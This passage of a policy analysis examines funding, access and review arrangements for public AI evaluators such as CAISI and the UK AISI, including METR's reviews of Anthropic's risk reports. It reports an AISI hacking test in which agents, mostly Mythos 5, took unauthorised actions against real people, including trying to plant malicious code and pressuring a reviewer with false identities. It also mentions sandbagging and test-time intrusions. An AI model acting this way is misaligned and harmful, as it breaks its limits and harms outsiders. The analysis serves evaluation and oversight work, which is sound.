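Congress first authorises a programme, which sets what an agency may do and suggests an amount, and then appropriates the money separately. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISSI needed. According to Transformer, a House rule also keeps a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Even if the bill passes, CAISSI will get only what Congress later appropriates.

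Regular appropriations still suit salaries best, because scientists are unlikely to leave a company for a job funded for one year. The other sources IFP lists suit particular needs.

A second bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation that could take money from industry and philanthropies to support NIST. IFP says the foundation could support fellowships and large joint projects, but that CAISSI would still need appropriations for its core work. Donations from the companies that CAISSI tests would also raise questions about its independence.

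NIST could also move money within its own budget. IFP notes that about 70% of the account that funds NIST's laboratories is flexible, and that CAISSI's work overlaps with that of NIST's existing AI staff. But according to Gates and Szakal, laboratory funding was $844 million in 2026, and both the administration's request and the House's figure for 2027 would cut it by about 14%. AI is the only programme that grows in the administration's request, so a further transfer to CAISSI would come from laboratories already facing cuts.

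NIST's parent department, Commerce, has a separate fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses. It could pay for servers and sandboxes, which last several years, but not for a permanent team. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff. IFP considers those measures too piecemeal to support even the limited version of the centre.

Shared national computers would also help with the cost of computing. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for another Obernolte bill, which would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing and data. He worries that advanced AI research will otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. A newsletter on the 2027 budget, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, lists $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers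 at two national laboratories.

If CAISSI got time on such machines, it could fine-tune open-weight models and run them at very large token budgets without paying commercial prices. It could run a closed model there only if the developer handed over the weights. The most capable US models are closed, so CAISSI would still have to test those on the developer's servers and either pay for the tokens or persuade the company to supply them free.

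### Whether money can close the gap

Kratsios himself raised the most common objection when he told the House committee that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more at a company. The pay gap is likely to be wide. In its 2027 request, NIST budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 for each new scientist, well below the $195,200 in IFP's plan, which is close to the limit of the ordinary federal pay scale. NIST also assumed that hiring delays would leave the equivalent of nine of the 34 posts empty in the first year.

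Supporters of more funding don't expect the government to match private pay. Kratsios wants experts to come for "tours of duty", and IFP points to special pay authorities that would let NIST pay team leaders more than the usual limit. CAISI has already hired well on a small budget. Transformer reports that many consider its technical staff among the best in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. But tours of duty are temporary, and the centre has lost staff this year. A team with high turnover has to keep relearning how to get the best out of each company's models, and extra money only partly solves that problem.

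Pay limits hiring, and so would Obernolte's bill, which caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may take on. He offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because he did not know the right number. If the cap stays and turns out to be low, a larger budget would go to contractors and computing instead of the staff who do most of the elicitation.

The second objection is that a public body will never catch up with companies that spend billions. AISI already has roughly the budget that IFP proposes for CAISSI, about $84 million a year, yet it still warns that it may underestimate what models can do. That budget would therefore probably not be enough for CAISSI to test models as thoroughly as developers do. AISI also often lacks access to fine-tuning, and more funding would not provide that access when a model is closed.

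AISI's funding seems to have made a difference. Transformer looked at what OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and what Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable, and found that the companies credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This evidence is only suggestive, because CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not publish, and AISI might do better for reasons other than money.

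A public evaluator does not need to spend as much as a developer to get close to its results. In AISI's example of a hacking test, a model tested with a tenth of the developer's token budget per attempt would score about 18 percentage points lower. That gap could still put the model below a danger threshold that it would cross with the full budget. But each further doubling of the budget costs twice as much as the last for about the same gain, so a public body would do better to close most of the gap and publish the curve of score against budget than to pursue the last few points.

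Matching the developer may also be the wrong goal. When the danger is misuse, evaluators need to get more out of a model than an attacker could. Few criminal groups could spend $5.7 million a year on computing or employ 150 specialists, so the larger plan should show what most of them could do with a model. A hostile state could spend far more. IFP's plan is therefore much more useful for defending against ordinary misuse than for finding the limit of what a model can do.

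IFP's international comparison is less useful. IFP calculates that if the US spent as large a share of its government budget on this work as the UK does, CAISI would get $850 million a year. The cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country doing it, so the figure is better evidence of what the US could afford than of what CAISI needs.

More money would also do little if nobody acted on the results. According to Transformer, CAISSI tested the technology but had little influence on the 2026 decision to restrict exports of Mythos and Fable, and no law requires officials or companies to listen to it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that at $20 million a year the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". The case for $84 million or $100 million depends on giving it more to do.

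### The cost of containment

Testing a model harder also makes the test more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI gave several models in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI chose these conditions because a capable attacker would have internet access and because it wanted to see the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

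Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt. Some tasks contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the exercise, but agents also broke the limits when they had everything they needed.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had been watching the attempts as they ran. AISI then reviewed all 122 attempts with automated scans and expert readers, and began auditing older tests for similar behaviour. It is now adding finer controls on what agents can reach online, live monitoring that can block them, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

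Most of this takes staff time, and IFP's plan has no heading for containment. Some of the cost also rises with the length of the test. A person cannot read every step of a run that uses a billion tokens, so evaluators need other models to monitor it, which leaves less computing money for the tests. Tighter controls can also lower scores, because an agent that cannot download a tool it needs may fail at a task that a real attacker would complete. A sealed copy of the parts of the internet the agent needs can avoid this problem, but someone has to build it and keep it up to date.

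Money does not guarantee containment, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows, but AISI had a security team to spot the traffic and shut the tests down within an hour. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff. If Congress gave it the computing power for much longer attacks without the people to supervise them, its tests would produce higher scores but put the public at greater risk.

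## The case for giving public evaluators developers' access and tools

A public evaluator can't buy everything it needs to test a closed model, so some people want developers to share what they already have. A developer has usually built a good harness for its model, made a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests, and learned which prompts and settings work best. It can share these with fairly little effort or expense. A public evaluator would need months of skilled work to rebuild the harness, and it couldn't make a helpful-only version of a closed model however much it spent.

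In the notation used earlier, the evaluator tries a set of methods T and the developer a set D. An evaluator that receives the developer's methods can try both:

max s(m) for m in T or D ≥ max s(m) for m in D

An evaluator that can use the developer's methods closes the elicitation gap, and may even get a higher score than the developer if one of its own methods works better. This assumes it has the time and computing power to run the developer's methods in full. If CAISI had used DeepSeek's harness but kept its own token cap, it might still have scored below 80.6%.

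Information from developers also helps evaluators. In 2024, UK AISI asked for regular discussions, before and during a test, with the company staff most experienced in evaluating the model. It wanted to know which elicitation techniques worked, and to see the company's internal results to calibrate its own. CAISI's shortfall on V4 Pro is visible only because DeepSeek published its score. On a test of weapons-related skills, the developer may keep its score confidential, and an evaluator that got less out of the model than the developer did could not tell.

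### What access can include

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what evaluators could receive. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. It can also include the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version of the model, and the ability to switch off classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers). Grey-box access adds access to some of the model's internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change all the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) and retrain it towards any objective.

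Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with visible reasoning, a helpful-only version, earlier versions from training, and filters off | System prompt, the model's tools, topics in its training data, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
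| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Tool settings, detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: all activations, custom training objectives, full access to filters | Harness design, full test reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

AL1 mainly keeps evaluators from mistaking a model's refusal for inability. The visible reasoning also helps, because it can show that the model declined or held back on a task it could have done. Twenty business days gives evaluators time to repair and rerun failed tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or build a harness for the model. Even with AL1, the result depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks to try.

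AL2 deals with abilities that prompting fails to bring out, since fine-tuning can often recover them. It also helps with rare answers. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the text before it. An evaluator who can see those probabilities can calculate the chance of a whole answer:

log P(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

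If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries on average, an evaluator who samples it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability in a single pass. This works only for answers the evaluator can write out in advance, so it helps with short factual questions but not much with a long hacking task, which a model could complete in too many ways to list.

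AL3 is meant partly to help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers working on open-weight models have used white-box methods to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has tried these methods on a closed model, so their benefit for closed models is still a prediction.

The access levels are a poor match for the causes of low scores on hacking and software tests. Evaluators get the harness design only at AL3, along with full access to the model's internals. But a harness contains no weights, and CAISI gave a difference in agent software as one likely reason for its low V4 Pro score. Charnock and colleagues put harness design at AL3 because sharing it could expose valuable trade secrets and details useful to attackers. They also say developers may mix levels, so an evaluator of hacking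 skills could reasonably ask for AL1 plus the harness.

None of the access levels includes a token allowance. A developer could give AL3 access and still set usage limits too low for AISI's 50-million-token runs. For long tasks, a larger allowance might help the evaluator more than anything AL2 adds.

The three kinds of access also depend on one another. An evaluator with only a week to test a model can't make much use of full test transcripts or a fine-tuning service. Extra time is less useful if the evaluator can only send prompts to a model that refuses them.

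### The voluntary agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the current administration's priorities.

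By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which covers an important part of AL1. The agreements also support testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part. NIST described "information-sharing" in general terms but announced no minimum testing time and no right to fine-tune a model, use the developer's harness or consult its engineers. Individual developers may offer these privately.

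Companies can also decline review. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models.

AISI's access has varied from model to model. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. That is barely enough for the quickest of AISI's three tiers of testing, and even the lowest access level requires about four times that long.

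Developers have sometimes shared more when evaluators were testing their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters were built, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters gave to prompts. That goes well beyond access to the model alone, but it was meant to help the institutes break the filters and wouldn't by itself show how capable the underlying model was.

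For capability tests, AISI can have filters switched off altogether, as it did in its July hacking tests. AISI, which calls itself a "trusted testing partner", says the versions of the models it used in those tests were not on sale. An evaluator with more money but no agreement with the developers could not have run the same tests.

Developers can also withdraw this access. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of a model. About a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. By late September, both companies reportedly planned to withhold new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

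Anthropic did not explain its decision, which came soon after AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment. UK officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among US companies. Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable US testers, which fits the officials' explanation better than a response to the incident, though those testers had not just had an accident like AISI's.

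Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a UK think tank, expects more refusals. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him calling any UK strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, since companies still gain from AISI's findings. But AISI could lose access to the leading models within weeks, while a team and a set of tests take years to build.

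### The European rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that, under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data and past test results where these suit the risk and the method.

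The Code requires signatories to reduce the risk that a test understates a model's capabilities through poor elicitation or fails to notice sandbagging. For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with the models' reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same versions in full risk assessments before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar.

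However, the Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings. Under their reading, a developer could provide the minimum access without sharing its harness or allowing fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside evaluators had a week or less with the model even though it came out after the Code, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

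The Code also does little for the EU AI Office's own testing, because it mainly concerns evaluators that work with the developer. Article 92 of the AI Act separately lets the Commission request access to a model through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. A broad reading of "technical means" might include a fine-tuning service or the developer's harness, but the article does not mention either.

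The threat of a fine gives the EU a much firmer basis for access than AISI has, but it is only four months old, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. A developer might also avoid a request by keeping a model out of Europe, because the act applies to models placed on the EU market. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

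### The 30-day window in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The government helps choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026).

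The order covers a model if its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass, and the order has no equivalent test for biological or chemical risks. Some critiques, including the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), call for involving outside assessors. The order does not name CAISI, though it requires the agencies in charge to consult NIST's director.

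The order's maximum of 30 days contains 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the EU Code's usual minimum. Government testers might have somewhat longer before the public release, since the window closes when trusted partners receive the model. But the order's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only a week, and testers would then be no better off than those who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5.

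The order provides only for access to the model and doesn't promise a helpful-only version, fine-tuning, a harness or help from the company's engineers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects participating companies to face closer questioning about a model's design, training data and test results, so officials may get more than model access in practice.

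The government has kept the framework secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models and restricts which employees can use a model during the review. It also requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was unclear as of October 13 whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to models even from companies that want to work with it.

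### Leaks and theft

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share. Someone who can see a model's token probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. White-box access can expose more, perhaps even the weights in extreme cases. A helpful-only model could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Staff who test models from several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

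Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators rarely need a copy of the model. A developer can run it on its own servers and let the evaluator fine-tune it or read some of its internals through an API. The developer can also issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and log every action. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work at the company's offices, as inspectors do in other industries.

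Public evaluators can take precautions against leaks too. AISI gives staff access only to the projects they work on, lists each group's members by name, and uses code names for companies and test exercises. It also pays for regular attempts to break into its systems. These measures should make leaks less likely, though there is no public record of how often evaluators have leaked developers' secrets.

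The reply is convincing for black-box access and most grey-box access. Testers can fine-tune a model through an API without the weights leaving the developer's servers, and several companies have sold similar services to ordinary customers. The reply is less convincing for white-box access. Secure enclaves are protected hardware that can run a model without revealing it to the tester, but they still require everyone involved to be online at once. Related privacy tools are slow on large computations. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such tools.

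A harness is easier to steal than a model because it is ordinary software that someone can copy in seconds. The developer could protect the code by keeping it on its own servers and letting the evaluator start runs remotely. But this would make it harder for the evaluator to see how the harness works or adapt it, and harder to tell whether borrowed tools bias the results.

Testing on the developer's servers also exposes the evaluator's secrets. If the company keeps logs, it can read the tests and might later train on them, so AISI asks companies to guarantee that they won't record its prompts. Such guarantees may not be enough for the classified US tests. The NSA presumably can't send classified material to an ordinary company server, so it may need to run the model inside a classified system. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems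 creates a target for attackers. The risk of theft is a serious drawback for those tests, and officials need strong security wherever the weights are stored.

Controls against leaks would not have prevented AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against real people. Developers' own agents have also broken into outside systems during tests, so keeping models away from public evaluators wouldn't remove the danger. A developer could reasonably require live monitoring and network limits before switching off its filters.

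### Company staff and release dates

Giving evaluators access also takes up the time of staff who are busy preparing a release. They have to set up accounts, prepare the special versions, answer questions and check that the evaluator follows the security rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to manage each evaluation and adopt standard terms, so that staff don't negotiate every test from scratch.

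The direct cost is probably modest. Suppose a developer assigns two engineers to help half-time for four weeks, or about one person-month. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year, that would cost about $29,000. Even at five times that rate, it would cost less than $150,000. Losing the work those engineers would otherwise do matters more, and the loss grows if AISI, CAISI, the EU AI Office and several private evaluators all ask for the same help. Joint tests, like the one AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3, would let a developer explain its tools once.

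Release delays are a bigger concern for developers. An earlier draft of the executive order asked for models 90 days before release. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, objected, and later called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases, according to Insurance Journal (2026). He is right if the tests can run alongside the developer's final checks. If the model is ready to ship when the window opens, testing could delay its release by up to 30 days.

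Evaluators who start earlier may test something different from what the public gets, because a model can change a good deal in its last 20 business days of development. The White House has encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar to the final one, but nobody has settled how similar it must be. Evaluators could use the proxy to adapt the harness and find good prompts, then run the decisive tests on the final version.

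AISI also saves time by writing and reviewing its tests before it receives a model, so that it can run them immediately. It can't prepare the elicitation in the same way, since it has to learn how the new model behaves. A developer's harness and notes would save the most time here. An evaluator who starts with a working set-up can spend a short testing window looking for improvements.

The release of GPT-5.6 suggests that testing may not be the main cause of delay. OpenAI had planned a general release on June 26, 2026, but limited it to a preview for a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a broad release by July 8, twelve days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse such requests, because the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's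 Mythos and Fable models off the market two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview.

If officials can hold back a model for as long as they like, developers have a reason to share as little as possible before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government's actions that June made that assurance less credible. A window with a published end date would help, because a developer would know that cooperating could delay its release by at most a fixed number of days.

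Evaluators can run quick tests for serious dangers before release and continue with long runs and fine-tuning afterwards. If the later tests find a problem in a closed model, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so early access matters most for powerful open models, which the US framework leaves out.

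## The case for checking developers' own tests instead of repeating them

A small public team could leave most of the testing to developers and check how well they did it. The team would read the developer's test records, rerun a sample of the tests, and ask for better evidence where the records are weak. Vehicle regulators do something similar when they let car makers run official tests and then repeat a few themselves.

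Checking developers' tests is attractive mainly because it costs less than repeating them. Ten very long hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost CAISSI about $600,000 in tokens for every model it tested. If the developer has already run those tasks, reading the transcripts costs only staff time. The reviewer also needs less access to the model than a tester would, but much more access to the company's records.

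### What a reviewer would check

The token budget is the quickest thing to check. Most published scores don't include it, so the reviewer will often have to ask for it. The number of failed attempts that ran out of tokens is also worth requesting, because a high number suggests the budget was too small.

The developer should also supply its scores at several token budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the reviewer can then estimate roughly what a longer run would show. In AISI's example, a model gains about 5.4 points with each doubling of the budget, so a developer that stopped at 30% could expect about 48% with ten times the tokens. If the developer's danger threshold were 40%, the reviewer would have good reason to ask for the longer run.

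Next, the reviewer finds out which version of the model the developer tested. An early version may score lower than the one released to the public. Repeating the most important tests on the final version would show whether it did.

Refusals can also lower a score. The developer may have used a helpful-only version, switched off the filters but left the trained refusals in place, or relied on jailbreaks. In each case, the reviewer can ask what share of attempts ended in a refusal. If a model solved 20% of the tasks and refused another 15%, it could have solved at most 35% without the refusals, unless it also held back on tasks it didn't openly refuse.

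The reviewer should then read some of the failed attempts to see why they failed. A tool may have crashed, or the automatic scoring may have rejected a correct answer. Even careful testers make mistakes, as AISI did in its July 2026 hacking tests. Suppose a fraction q of the failures came from faults in the test. If the reviewer reads n failed attempts, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one such fault is:

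1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If faults caused 10% of the failures, reading 29 transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding one. At 5% it takes 59 transcripts, and at 1% it takes 299. These numbers barely depend on how many attempts the developer made, so a small team can check a very large test. But nobody can read 29 transcripts of a billion tokens each, so the reviewer would need AI models to search them, and those models may miss faults.

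The same formula applies to reruns, in which the reviewer retries tasks that the model failed, using more tokens or a different harness. If the new method would succeed on 10% of attempts, 29 reruns have a 95% chance of at least one success. At AISI's highest price per token, 29 runs of 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $43,500, compared with about $530,000 to run AISI's whole suite of short tasks five times at that length. One success would show that the developer had missed something, though the reviewer would need more runs to learn how much.

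Omissions are harder to check. The developer may have dropped tasks that gave awkward results, or run out of time to fine-tune the model as planned. Reviewers can spot such gaps more easily if the developer writes down its tests and thresholds in advance, because they can then compare the plan with the report. Comparing the internal and public versions of a report also helps. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage risk from its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

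### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what this kind of checking can achieve. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part of the August 2026 report about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers were judging the risk of a catastrophe, not the accuracy of capability scores, so their review is only indirect evidence about how well someone could check a developer's elicitation.

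The three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Even if each had spent a full month on it, the review would have cost less than $90,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person per year. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions.

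METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. But it thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

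The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rerunning capability tests would probably not have revealed this.

METR's conclusion still depends on good elicitation. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, somebody has to know what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger "covert capabilities" than the company believes, and METR could not rule that out by reading the report.

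An earlier review shows the same problem more clearly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

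METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests. So reading the report was enough to show that Anthropic's argument was weak, but not whether its conclusion was true. A public evaluator that gave up testing altogether would often be in the same position.

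METR had much more information for its next major assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

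METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore be useful on borderline results, where a developer's wording may determine whether anyone outside the company becomes concerned. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as Brinsa notes, so readers largely have to trust METR's judgment.

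### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside checks of this kind may soon become more common in the United States. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers.

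The companies later agreed to dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

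An auditor who checks whether a company monitors dangerous capabilities properly could ask about token budgets, refusals and failed attempts. The accord's broad terms don't require this, so a lot depends on the standards due in January, which the companies will write for themselves. Their earlier safety policies were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

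Many of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". An auditor can't easily show that a company broke a promise to do something "as appropriate". A standard that required the company to publish capability curves and state how it removed refusals would be much easier to check. The companies could also borrow from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

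The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint independent assessors for the hacking tests under Executive Order 14409, which lets the government see some models before their wider release. The director of the NSA sets the standard for those tests and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that universities and non-profits run for the government on long-term contracts. It names four candidates: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

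The centres don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies that run the tests, which should keep the extra cost manageable. Their staff aren't civil servants, which would ease the pay problem that limits hiring at CAISI. Federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

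This is a sensible way to get more reviewers quickly, especially for classified work. But the centres rely on the Defense Department and other agencies for their income, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The proposal also covers only hacking, so biological and chemical tests would need a separate arrangement.

### What a reviewer can miss

Critics of this approach point out that a reviewer can miss a method that nobody has tried. With Project Naptime's harness, for example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited far more software flaws than it had in the original CyberSecEval 2 test. A reviewer could have found no errors in the original test's records and approved a score that was far too low.

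A reviewer who sees the work of several developers has some protection against this, because one company may use a method that another has overlooked. The reviewer can ask the second company whether it has tried something similar, although confidentiality would limit how much detail the reviewer could share. Rerunning failed tasks with an independent harness is a better safeguard, but it requires people who can build one. The objection is strong enough that a public evaluator should keep some skilled testers even if it spends most of its time on reviews. Without them, it would also slowly lose the experience it needs to judge other people's tests.

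Another worry is that auditors are lenient with the companies that pay them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that personal ties can matter as much as payment. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

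METR's record partly answers this objection, because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence sharply even when the company could have blocked publication. That doesn't show that other auditors would do the same, particularly commercial firms that hope to keep a client. The objection applies most to the auditors that companies will hire under the accord. It applies much less to AISI, CAISSI or a federally funded centre, since taxpayers would pay for the review.

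The last objection, that a check is only as good as the disclosure behind it, is harder to answer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A reviewer who sampled only the original 141,000 could not have found it.

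The same episode suggests that outside reviews can improve disclosure. Anthropic found the missing files because it was preparing them for METR, and it then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious as the first four. Reviewers can also look for records themselves if the company lets them. In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require redactions in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

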